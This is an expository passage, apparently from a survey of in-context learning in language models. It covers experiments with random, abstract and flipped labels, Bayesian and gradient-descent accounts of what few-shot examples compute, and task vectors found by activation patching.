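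With random labels, even the smallest models scored above chance. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 was about 10 points above chance and the smallest OPT about 5. Accuracy hardly rose with model size or more examples, whereas with abstract labels it rose with both. Small models mostly scored lower with abstract labels than with random ones, but the largest models scored clearly higher with abstract labels when given 32 examples. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples with abstract labels to match their accuracy with ordinary labels. Accuracy with abstract labels rose more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

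The two scores behave differently, but neither measures only the ability it is meant to measure. Random labels mislead a model that learns from them, so a strong learner may score poorly on the recognition test. In the learning test, the inputs are still readable film reviews, so a model can guess that the classes are favourable and unfavourable. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might solve the abstract-label tasks by mapping the pattern back to concepts from pretraining, which one could call an advanced form of recognition.

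### Labels that contradict what the model knows

With flipped labels, every favourable review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". A model that recognises the task as ordinary sentiment classification will therefore give the opposite answers to one that learns the new labelling from the examples. Wei and colleagues gave models 16 examples per class and scored their answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would score 0% and one that ignored them would keep its usual score.

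Averaged over the tasks, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Small models changed much less and often stayed above 50%. All the original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell at most to about chance. Instruction tuning improved accuracy when the labels were "foo" and "bar", by 9.6% for the smallest PaLM model, but it made models less likely to reverse familiar labels. Base PaLM models went as low as 31% with flipped labels, while their instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance.

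Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges in large models. Kossen and colleagues dispute a sharp divide between small and large models, because in their experiments models as small as 7 billion parameters also shifted their predictions towards flipped labels. The models they tested followed flipped labels at better than chance but remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and the gap levelled off well before the prompt was full. Examples near the end of the prompt also counted for more than earlier ones, whereas a conventional learning algorithm would weigh all the examples equally and eventually follow them.

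Newer small models show a similar conflict. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Given eight examples with flipped labels, an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters fell from about 90% accuracy to 47.4% on a set of film reviews, and 52.6% of its answers matched the flipped labels. It had stopped following the labels' usual meaning without adopting the new one. The paper cites a "semantic override rate" of zero as proof that small models cannot flip labels. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, so it would be zero for any model. The prompts also included an instruction to classify the sentiment, which reinforces the usual meaning, and had a quarter as many examples as Wei and colleagues used. The accuracy figures do support a weaker claim, that a few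 contrary examples disrupt the answers of models this size more than they teach them the new labels.

### Do the abilities compete during training?

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, ran the random-label and abstract-label tests on each model's final checkpoint and 16 intermediate ones. They counted an interval between checkpoints as competition if one score rose and the other fell, each by more than one percentage point. They measured the intensity of the competition by dividing the fall by the rise.

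Every model Wang and colleagues examined showed some competition, and a few showed it in more than half of the intervals. Models with more intense competition tended to end up worse at ordinary few-shot tasks, with a correlation of −0.591. In the Pythia family, a set of models that differ mainly in size, competition was less intense in larger models, with one exception. The researchers suggest that larger networks have enough neurons for each ability to use separate ones.

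These data are too weak to justify the word "competition". Two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time, and a correlation across a small group of models with different training data could have many causes. The experiment does show that the best checkpoint for one test is often not the best for the other. Wang and colleagues therefore combined the predictions of two such checkpoints, and a pair of small models then beat a single model more than twice their combined size.

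### Memorised text or a general procedure

Most of these experiments used models released between 2019 and 2023, and standard datasets that may have been in the training text. A model that has seen a dataset may recognise it without having any general skill. To rule this out, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, built tasks from randomly chosen tokens. In the simplest task, a prompt contains a random sequence, random filler and then the sequence again without its last token, which the model has to supply. The training text is unlikely to contain the same string.

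Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters got this right 93 to 100% of the time, so they cannot have been relying on memorised passages. But when Niu and colleagues drew tokens from different parts of the model's vocabulary list, where later tokens tend to be rarer, accuracy fell with rarity in every Pythia model. For the largest, with 12 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.76. The gap between common and rare tokens shrank early in training, then levelled off without closing. The models may represent rare tokens poorly, in which case the copying procedure itself could still be general. Either way, how well a model can use new material in a prompt depends on how often the tokens in that material appeared in training.

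Small changes to a task also affected accuracy. The largest Pythia copied a ten-token sequence 99.9% of the time, but only 70.7% when different random tokens interrupted the two copies. When the examples showed that the answer was always the word in a certain position out of four, the model was right 77.8% of the time for the first position and 90.1% for the last, but only 22.4% for the second and 29.7% for the third. Since "give the second word" is no more complicated a rule than "give the last word", the difference suggests that training prepared the model for some rules much better than for others, and that learning from a prompt works best for rules close to those the model already uses.

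### Hard cases for the distinction

The foo/bar prompt combines a stored skill with new labels. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) proposes that the model's earlier layers infer the answer in a form that does not depend on the label words, and that later layers turn that answer into the matching label from the examples.

They tested this with activation patching on four base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, the task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. One prompt used the labels "true" and "false", and the other used "cat" and "dog" with a different pair of sentences as the query. They chose cases where the model would answer "true" to the first prompt and "dog" to the second, and then copied the residual stream at the last token from the first run into the second. In Gemma-7B the outcome depended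 on the layer:

| Layers patched | Usual output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 17 | "dog" | The first run has not yet worked out its answer |
| 18 to 20 | "cat" | The answer from the first run, in the label words of the second |
| 21 to 27 | increasingly "true" | The first run has already chosen its word |

The middle row matters most because neither run would have produced "cat" on its own. At those layers, the patch had the predicted effect at least 70% of the time in nearly all label sets.

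The later layers might have received only a description of the sentences and solved the task again. To check, Tao and colleagues used a first prompt that demonstrated a different task, such as detecting negation, which the second prompt did not indicate. The answer to that task still carried over, though less consistently, so the earlier layers had solved at least part of it. The experiments mostly left out prompts on which the model was less than 70% accurate, and they do not show what the inference stage computes.

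This account would also explain why random labels often reduce performance only slightly. When the labels are the usual words, the model can infer an answer and express it without the input-label pairs. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", it needs the pairs, but only to learn which label stands for which class. One prompt can therefore involve recognition at one stage and learning at another.

Demonstrations can show a model a new combination of tasks it already knows. In the list "Niagara Falls, Ottawa. Taj Mahal, New Delhi. Machu Picchu,", the answer is "Lima", the capital of the country that contains the landmark. A model may know which country each landmark is in and what every capital is, yet rarely have met a text that goes straight from landmarks to capitals. Task location doesn't quite describe this case, because there may be no single stored task to locate, but the examples don't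 teach any new facts either.

Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, studied combinations of this kind with artificial rules. Each case in their prompts had several attributes that could be low, medium or high, and a rule might require one attribute to be low and another to be medium or high. They gave instruction-tuned models with 24 to 72 billion parameters 100 or 200 labelled cases, enough to leave only one possible rule. The models often labelled new cases accurately but did poorly when asked to state the rule, typically including irrelevant attributes and allowing too many levels.

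By Pan and colleagues' definitions, these models had learned a task, since the labels came from new pairs. It is less clear what they had learned. Given a hundred or more cases, a model could label many new ones by their resemblance to earlier ones, without representing the rule. It could also use a rule that it cannot state. Further training on both stating rules and predicting labels improved the statements without harming the predictions, and the improvement carried over to other types of rule. The original failure to state the rules was therefore partly a matter of expression or habit.

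In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inputs instead of the labels. In one version of each prompt, a fixed substitution replaced part of the vocabulary, so that, for example, every "school" became "apple". In the other version, each affected word became a different random word every time it appeared. Both versions look like nonsense, but only the fixed substitution can be reversed. If a model does better on the fixed version, the improvement must come from regularities in the prompt, because a random cipher is almost certainly absent from the training data.

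With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B classified product reviews with 72.3% accuracy under the fixed cipher and 64.7% under the random one. With 50 examples the gap grew to about 10 points. Across four datasets and four base models, most gaps were smaller, and a few were zero or slightly negative. A 70-billion-parameter Llama did better under both ciphers, but its gap was no wider.

Fang and colleagues take the gap as a measure of task learning. The comparison is careful, but a model could gain from the fixed cipher without deciphering anything. If "love" always becomes "today", then "today" will appear mostly in favourable reviews, and the model can associate it directly with the favourable label. When the researchers examined the middle layers, they found only weak signs of decoding.

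A cipher that appears only rarely in the training text would fall between recognition and learning. The model might have stored some of the substitutions and need examples for the rest. Niu and colleagues' results on rare tokens give some reason to expect performance to decline gradually as the cipher becomes less familiar, with no point at which recognition stops and learning begins.

### Kind or degree

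In these debates, "learning" can mean that the pairing of inputs and labels matters, that the mapping is absent from training, or that the prompt has to supply a lot of information. These conditions do not always occur together. The last column of the table shows how much information the prompt has to supply, in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options.

| Prompt | Does the pairing matter? | Is the mapping stored? | Information needed |
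|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks and countries, with eight possible relations | No | Yes | 3 bits |
| Birthplaces or workplaces, with the same people and cities | Yes | Yes | 1 bit |
| Complaints and compliments as "bar" and "foo" | Yes | The classes are, the names are not | 1 bit |
| Random cipher on 1,000 tokens | Yes | No | About 8,500 bits |

The figures apply only if the model has already narrowed the possibilities to those listed. In that case, picking out a stored relation takes more information than learning what "foo" and "bar" stand for. The birthplace prompt counts as learning under Pan and colleagues' definition, although every fact and relation in it is already stored. Their definition therefore depends on where in the prompt the useful information lies, not on whether the task is new. The cases form a range whether measured by information or by familiarity. A Bayesian account,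 in which examples shift probability among possible tasks, treats them the same way.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, replace the single distinction between recognising and learning a task with two scales, one for how strongly the model has recognised the task and one for how closely any example resembles the query. They estimate the first by converting the residual stream at a label into vocabulary scores at each layer and checking how high a word for the task ranks. In a list of countries and their capitals, "capital" reached first place at layer 17, but with "foo" and "bar" as the labels it did not rank at all.

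When models recognised the task and no example resembled the query, one example worked nearly as well as many, and wrong labels did little harm. When they didn't recognise the task but a similar example was present, they copied that example's label, right or wrong. When they didn't recognise the task and no example was similar, they tended to repeat the first label in the prompt. These results usefully correct the two-way division, because copying a similar example's label is neither recognising a task nor learning a rule, though it can look like learning in a test with new labels.

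Recognising a known task and learning a new one could still rely on different mechanisms inside the network. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced four circuits in small transformers and found two qualitatively different uses of the context. In one, the model estimates statistics from the sequence. In the other, it encodes pieces of the context, pools them into a vector that represents the hidden task, and uses that vector to process the new input. This second circuit, called a task recognition head, can also handle tasks absent from the training set, though under stricter conditions. The two mechanisms are therefore separate, but they do not divide neatly into one for known tasks and one for new tasks.

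Task recognition and task learning may not need separate mechanisms. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studied a kernel machine, a simple learner that makes predictions by comparing a new case with its training cases using a fixed measure of similarity. It was trained on prompts generated from 16 linear rules, then tested on inferring a rule from a handful of examples. With a moderate amount of training data, it came close to recovering a new rule from the examples. With more data, its estimate moved towards the nearest of the 16 training rules, which is the best policy if no other rules ever occur. The same learner thus went from something like task learning to something like task recognition as its training set grew. Different trends on the random-label and abstract-label tests are therefore only weak evidence that a language model contains two separate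 mechanisms.

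## Two theories of what the examples compute

Two theories describe what a language model computes from the examples in a few-shot prompt. In the Bayesian theory, the examples are evidence about a hidden task, and the model weighs the tasks from its training by how well each one fits the prompt. In the gradient-descent theory, the network's layers run a small learning algorithm on the examples without changing its weights.

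### Examples as evidence about a hidden task

Documents tend to keep to one subject and one form. A short biography often gives a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that infers the text is a biography can predict the next word better. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, call this kind of hidden property a document's concept. They suggest that models learn to infer concepts during pretraining and then do the same with a few-shot prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model can infer a concept in which nationalities follow names, and complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

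The prediction is then an average over concepts:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(\theta)\, p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)$$

Here θ is a concept and *y* is the next token. (Xie and colleagues use an integral instead of a sum to allow for concepts that vary continuously.) The prior, *p*(θ), is how common the concept was in the training text. The likelihood, *p*(prompt | θ), is how probable the prompt would be if θ were the right concept. The posterior, which is each concept's weight in the average, is the product of the two, scaled so that the values for all concepts add up to one.

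Suppose that a landmark in a list can come with its country or its city, and that the training text favours cities, so "country" has a prior of 0.2 and "city" 0.8. The pair "Merlion, Singapore" fits both equally well, because Singapore is a city and a country, and the posterior stays where it was. "Colosseum, Italy" has a likelihood of, say, 0.5 under "country" and 0.01 under "city". This gives

$$p(\text{country} \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.01} \approx 0.93$$

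A second example with the same likelihoods raises the figure to about 0.998. The last column of the table assumes that the model would answer "Greece" with probability 0.95 if it assigned probability 1 to "country", and never if it assigned probability 1 to "city".

| Examples before "Parthenon," | Odds of country to city | Probability of "country" | Probability of "Greece" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
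| Merlion, Singapore | 1 to 4 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| The same, then Colosseum, Italy | 12.5 to 1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| The same, then Niagara Falls, Canada | 625 to 1 | 0.998 | 0.95 |

A false pair such as "Colosseum, Canada" can be as informative as a true one. It is improbable under both concepts, but more so under "city", since Canada is not a city. If its likelihoods were 0.001 and 0.00002, their ratio would again be 50, and the posterior would move as far as it does for the true pair. The theory can therefore account for why random labels often reduce performance only slightly. The argument fails if the model also assigns probability to tasks like "name a wrong country", because the false pair would be evidence for them.

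Real models benefit from examples that rule out alternatives. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, asked two Qwen3 models to name the sport associated with a country. Some prompts used distinctive national sports as examples, and others used sports that several rules could explain. With eight examples, the larger model was right 60.2% of the time after the distinctive ones and 20.2% after the ambiguous ones. The smaller model scored 55.9% and 16.4%. The result fits the Bayesian theory, but nearly any account of few-shot prompting would predict that clearer examples help.

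### What the proof requires

A few-shot prompt does not look like a training document. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such jump could mislead a model that is trying to infer the concept. The main result of Xie and colleagues is that inference can succeed anyway. They compare the right concept θ* with each rival θ and require that

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

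The left side adds up how differently the two concepts predict each of the *k* tokens in an example. The right side bounds the error from the unnatural start of each example and from the separator between examples. When the condition holds for every rival, each new example multiplies the rivals' weight by a factor that is below one on average, so their weight shrinks exponentially. The model's answers then approach the best possible as the number of examples grows. When some rival is too similar for the condition to hold, longer examples still help, because the extra error falls roughly in proportion to 1/*k*. The inputs therefore provide evidence themselves, in addition to the evidence from how they are paired with answers.

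The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The model reproduces the distribution of its training text exactly.
- A hidden Markov model generates each document. It moves at random between hidden states, each of which emits tokens, and the concept sets the probabilities of the moves.
- The concept behind the prompt is one that occurred in pretraining.
- The separator is not much more probable under one concept than another.
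- The right concept gives every move between states some probability, so an odd sequence cannot rule it out.

Natural text meets few of these conditions. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the result has not been proved for arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

To test the theory under conditions close to those it assumes, Xie and colleagues generated GINC, a dataset with five concepts and 1,000 training documents totaling about 10 million tokens. Transformers trained on it became more accurate as the number and length of examples in the prompt increased, up to 64 examples of ten tokens each. Accuracy did not improve with more examples when the training text came from a single concept. In-context learning also failed when the training text contained every possible transition at random, so variety alone was not enough, and it failed on prompts from five concepts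 absent from training.

GINC also produced results that the proof does not explain. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. LSTMs, an older type of network without attention, did better than transformers. In one setting, a 12-layer transformer and an LSTM had nearly the same loss on held-out text like their training data (1.33 and 1.35), but with 64 examples the transformer was right 81.2% of the time and the LSTM 95.8%. Two models can evidently predict text about equally well but differ greatly in how well they use examples. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) concludes more generally that a good average loss does not by itself show that a model behaves in a Bayesian way.

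A stricter test uses a property called the martingale condition. Suppose the order of the observations carries no information, as with repeated tosses of the same coin. A Bayesian who gives heads a probability of 60% might imagine the next toss, update on it, and predict the one after. Averaged over the imagined outcomes, the new prediction must still be 60%, because imagined data adds no evidence. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran tests of this kind on language models and found violations. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), they argued that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their result is evidence against Bayesian inference that treats examples as interchangeable, but it does not rule out Bayesian inference in which order matters, which would be reasonable for ordinary text.

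### Rare tasks and tasks missing from the training text

If the prior matters, then the mixture of tasks in the training text should affect how many examples a model needs. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, proved a bound on what they call the task-selection error of an ideal Bayesian predictor:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_\rho(\theta \,\|\, \theta^*)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1+\rho}{(1-\rho)\,T}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} + O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right)$$

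*D* measures how differently the inferred task θ and the true task θ* generate data, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that selects one version of this measure. *T* is the number of observations in the prompt, and π(θ*) is the prior of the true task. The error shrinks as the prompt gets longer and depends on the task's rarity only through a logarithm. In the landmark example, making the task a hundred times rarer means that the model needs little more than one extra example to reach the same probability. If "country" had a prior of 0.002 instead of 0.2, its probability would be 0.09 after one clear example, 0.83 after two and 0.996 after three.

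A training mixture with many unusual tasks, known as a heavy-tailed mixture, should therefore help a model adapt to an unfamiliar task. Azizian and Hasan also proved that such a mixture makes it harder to generalise from a limited number of training tasks. When they trained transformers to infer linear rules, heavy-tailed training gave lower errors on test rules far from the typical ones, but this advantage disappeared when there were few training tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, calculated the exact error of a simplified transformer and found that adding more distinct training tasks can increase it if the test tasks are too unlike them. All of these experiments used numerical problems, and nobody can directly determine the prior that web text gives to a task such as "name the landmark's country".

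No number of examples can make an ideal Bayesian model select a task with a prior of zero, because zero times any likelihood is zero. This is consistent with the failure on new concepts in GINC. Tong and colleagues distinguish two ways a prompt can go beyond the training text.

A prompt may give an unfamiliar instruction for a familiar task. In Indian English, "revert" can mean "reply", but a model's training data may have used the word mainly in code, where it means "undo". If the training data never paired "revert" with writing replies, applying Bayes' rule literally would rule out the intended task, whatever the examples showed. Tong and colleagues therefore assume that the model gives the instruction a low but nonzero probability under that task, by extrapolating from its scores for familiar wording. A misleading instruction that stays the same throughout the prompt then counts against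 the intended task by a fixed amount, while evidence from the examples accumulates and eventually outweighs it. If every example has a different misleading instruction, the evidence against the task accumulates too.

They illustrated this with additions in which a wrong symbol replaced the plus sign. When the examples consistently used "×" but gave sums as answers, Qwen3-235B's probabilities for the correct digits gradually settled as the number of examples grew to 50, but they kept jumping when the symbol changed from one example to the next. The researchers could not check whether the model had already seen such symbols used for addition, so the experiment tests the effect of consistent notation more than the effect of zero priors.

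In the other case, the task itself is absent from training. A model can still perform it by breaking it into familiar steps, but Tong and colleagues show that the errors of the steps add up, so one poorly identified step can spoil the result. In their analysis, the model produces each intermediate result in a separate call, so the analysis does not explain how a model could go from Machu Picchu to Lima while processing a single comma.

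### A learning algorithm inside the forward pass

The gradient-descent theory comes from experiments with numbers. Garg and colleagues (2022) introduced a test in which each prompt lists inputs and outputs of a new, randomly chosen linear function, then an input without its output. They trained transformers from scratch on such prompts, so the models had no stored facts to recall and had to work out each function from the examples. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) then constructed weights that make a chain of transformer layers perform one step of gradient descent, and found that trained transformers gave predictions close to those of standard regression methods.

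Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, needed only one attention layer, after removing the softmax. Suppose that a learner wants to predict *y* as *Wx* and starts with *W* = 0. Gradient descent changes *W* in the direction that reduces the average squared error on the *N* examples fastest, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η. One step gives

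$$W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i^{\top}, \qquad \hat{y} = W x_{\text{test}} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{test}})$$

In the resulting linear attention, the weight on each value is the product of its key and the attention query. The layer computes the same sum if the keys are the example inputs, the values are the example outputs and the attention query is the new input. The factor η/*N* goes into the layer's final matrix.

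Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule *y* = 2*x*, the new input is 3, and the learning rate is 0.2. The gradient step changes *W* from 0 to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction is 1 × 3 = 3. The attention layer multiplies each key by the attention query, which gives 3 and 6, and then computes the sum 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. The final matrix multiplies this by 0.1, which again gives 3.

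The right answer is 6, so the learner needs more steps. The network cannot store the new *W* in its weights, but it can subtract *W*'s predictions from the example outputs, which changes them from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. A second layer fits these remainders in the same way and adds 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5. Each further layer adds another step.

Training can find this solution. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples and compared it with one step of gradient descent at the best learning rate. The two had the same error, even on inputs larger than those in training, where both got worse. After a correction for scale, the layer's weights matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the error unchanged. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and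 Ma, 2023) proves that one such step is the best a single layer of this kind can do. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to speed up learning.

If an MLP processes the inputs before the attention layer, the network can apply the same step to the processed inputs and fit curves as well as straight lines. Its prediction is then a weighted sum of the example outputs, with more weight on examples whose processed inputs resemble the processed new input.

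### Does this apply to language models?

This formula fits the foo/bar prompt well. Each example contributes its label in proportion to its similarity to the new sentence, so the examples labeled "bar" contribute most when the new sentence is an unhappy customer's review. The formula doesn't fit the Parthenon prompt, because one step from *W* = 0 can only produce a mixture of the example outputs, "Canada" and "Italy", and no mixture of those two words is "Greece". The theory could account for this answer if the mixture kept only what the two outputs share, that both are countries, and another part of the network supplied the Parthenon's attributes. That would resemble the relation head and subject head in Vasudeva and colleagues' model, but the stored fact would then come from outside the learning algorithm.

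Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, raised several further objections:

- **Training.** The regression models practised on the same kind of task and layout that the test used. Language models acquire in-context learning from ordinary text.
- **Weights.** In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of the numbers in the key and query matrices would be zero for a model of LLaMA's size. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer values near zero. The factor η/*N* also requires the weights to depend on the number of examples.
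- **Order.** Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to order.
- **Behaviour.** On LLaMA-7B, examples in the prompt and actual fine-tuning on the same examples changed the model's output probabilities in different ways.

The objection about zeros is weak because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the matrices have to match their construction. The individual matrices could look different. The objection about order is stronger, though it applies mainly to gradient descent on a whole batch. Because attention runs only backwards, a network of several layers could at most perform a variant in which earlier and later examples have different roles.

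Dai and colleagues (2023) claimed that in-context learning is a hidden form of fine-tuning, but the comparison with fine-tuning shows that the two are not equivalent in LLaMA-7B. The network could still contain a smaller learner with its own inputs and outputs, like the one found in the regression experiments. Those experiments are still very different from practical language models. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that practical transformers use softmax attention and that the analyses assume tokens which already join an input to its output. Von Oswald and colleagues had partial answers to both objections. Gradient descent also described their softmax models, but less closely, and a two-layer network learned to join inputs and outputs by copying in its first layer, which left the second for a single gradient step.

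### Associative memory and counting

*In-Context Learning as Conditioned Associative Memory Retrieval* (ICML 2025) describes few-shot prompting using a Hopfield network, a classic model of memory that recovers a stored pattern from a partial or noisy one. Each example changes what the network retrieves, so the same query can bring back different memories after different examples, as in the Parthenon prompt. In experiments on a simplified language model, in-context learning worked better when the examples were accurate, resembled the query and came from a familiar setting, which is roughly what both main theories predict.

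In *Counting Hypothesis*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) propose that a model recalls many possible answers for every word at once and stores each kind in its own subspace, a set of directions in the residual stream. In "Paris: France, London: UK, Washington DC:", Paris might bring up both France and fashion, but only the geographical subspace appears in both examples, so the model uses that subspace to answer. In six models, they found that the answers and the separators before them often shared components, and that the final separator aligned with some of these more strongly in later layers. A measure based on the strongest components differed significantly between right and wrong answers in 11 of 18 combinations of model and task. These results are correlations, and neighbouring tokens might share components for many reasons. The hypothesis also assumes that all examples receive about equal attention,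 whereas a Bayesian model would give "Colosseum, Italy" much more influence than "Merlion, Singapore".

### Why neither theory is a mechanism yet

Both theories describe how answers should depend on examples, and many different networks could produce the same dependence. The Bayesian calculation, for example, becomes a simple sum after taking logarithms:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{country} \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\text{city} \mid \text{prompt})} = \log\frac{p(\text{country})}{p(\text{city})} + \sum_i \log\frac{p(\text{example}_i \mid \text{country})}{p(\text{example}_i \mid \text{city})}$$

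With the figures from the landmark list, the sum is −1.4 + 0 + 3.9 + 3.9 = 6.4, or odds of about 625 to 1. An attention head could compute it by collecting one term from each example. Another network might keep a running total and update it at every separator, and a third might have learned a separate response for each common combination of examples. LSTMs, which have no attention heads, also reached high accuracy on GINC, so the theory cannot depend on a particular arrangement of heads.

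The theory is also flexible, because a researcher must choose the prior and the likelihoods before comparing a model with an exact posterior. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), which used prompts such as "happy is positive", assumed a uniform prior and a likelihood ratio of 0.9 to 0.1. If a model departs from the predicted curve, a different prior or different likelihoods might restore the fit.

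The gradient-descent theory describes more of the mechanism, at least for linear attention, but other procedures can produce the same prediction. One gradient step from zero weights is equivalent to a vote among the examples, weighted by similarity. An attention head that copies labels from similar examples would give the same result without reducing any error. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) mentions work showing that transformers can also implement least squares, ridge regression and Lasso, three standard ways of fitting a linear rule.

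In regression, the two theories can lead to the same predictions. If the prior over linear rules and the noise are both normally distributed, the Bayesian average is exactly the prediction of ridge regression, which gradient descent can approximate. A transformer that matches this prediction could fit either theory, so this kind of regression is a poor way to choose between them.

### Observations that would separate them

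A simple test of the two theories is to add "Merlion, Singapore" to a prompt that already contains "Colosseum, Italy". Under the Bayesian theory with the figures above, the probability of "country" stays at 0.93, because the new pair is equally likely under both tasks. A single gradient step averages over the examples, so the Colosseum pair would contribute half of the result instead of all of it. The preference for "Greece" over "Athens" should then weaken, unless "Singapore" adds as much to that preference. This weakening could fail to appear if the model attends more to unambiguous examples, so an experimenter would also have to measure attention.

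Changing the training text would be more informative. One could train several small models on the same facts but vary how often lists give countries or cities. If the models are Bayesian, a rarer task should start at a disadvantage equal to the change in the logarithm of its prior odds, and each new example should add the same amount of evidence as before. The gradient-descent theory gives no reason to expect that exact shift. Success on a task known to be absent from training would count against the Bayesian theory, unless the task just combined familiar ones. Kossen and colleagues' test with private messages provides some evidence of this kind, but a Bayesian could reply that training covers many ways in which two writers differ.

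The gradient-descent theory also predicts that, in a network that takes several steps, the activations at each example's position hold the part of its answer left unexplained by the earlier steps. This remainder should shrink from layer to layer, and replacing it with the remainder from another prompt should change the final answer by the amount that the next step implies. Researchers who traced the complete circuit for one task found a lookup without a gradient-like step, which counts against the theory for that task.

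## The task vector and how examples add up to form it

The Bayesian and gradient-descent theories don't specify the form in which the result of reading the examples reaches the query. In October 2023, two groups independently reported that, for many simple tasks, most of that result fits into a single vector at the last token of the prompt. For example, in the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →", the correct completion is an antonym. If an experimenter copies one vector from the last arrow of such a prompt into the bare prompt "big →", the model will often answer "small".

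### Moving a hidden state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model handles a few-shot prompt in two stages. The first compresses the examples *S* into a vector θ, and the second applies θ to the query *x*:

$$\theta = \mathcal{A}(S), \qquad \text{answer} = f(x; \theta)$$

In an ordinary run the stages are hard to tell apart. The last arrow can attend to the query while the early layers are forming θ, and it can go on attending to the examples in the later layers. The procedure closes both routes. For antonyms it works like this:

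1. Give the model several antonym pairs and a dummy query, such as "fast →", and save the residual stream at the last arrow after layer *L*.
2. Run the model on "big →" alone, and overwrite the arrow's residual stream after layer *L* with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the answer is "small".

The dummy query keeps "big" out of the vector, and the second run contains no examples. Hendel and colleagues chose *L* by trying different layers on a separate set of queries, and an intermediate layer always worked best. They tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on seven LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. On average the vector preserved 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models reach with examples, compared with 10 to 20% for the bare query. The results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA show how much tasks differ:

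| Task | Bare query | Query and vector | Query and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| English to French | 15% | 70% | 84% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |

Overwriting the arrow's residual stream also erases any information about "big" already stored there, so whatever the model uses about the query must reach the arrow in later layers. Geva and colleagues found the same order in plain factual prompts, where the last position receives information about the relation first and the subject afterwards.

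In another test, Hendel and colleagues left a full set of examples in the prompt and inserted a vector for a different task. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a prompt about "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With two other pairs of tasks, the model performed the vector's task in 77% and 78% of cases. The inserted vector mostly determines what the later layers compute, even though they can still access the contradicting examples.

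### Summing the outputs of attention heads

Todd and colleagues began with a similar experiment, averaging the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts. When they added this average at layer 12 of GPT-J to prompts without examples, the model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The residual stream carries a lot of information besides the task, so they then looked for the attention heads that supply the task information.

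They first took each head's mean output at the last token over a set *P* of prompts with ten correct examples of task *t*:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

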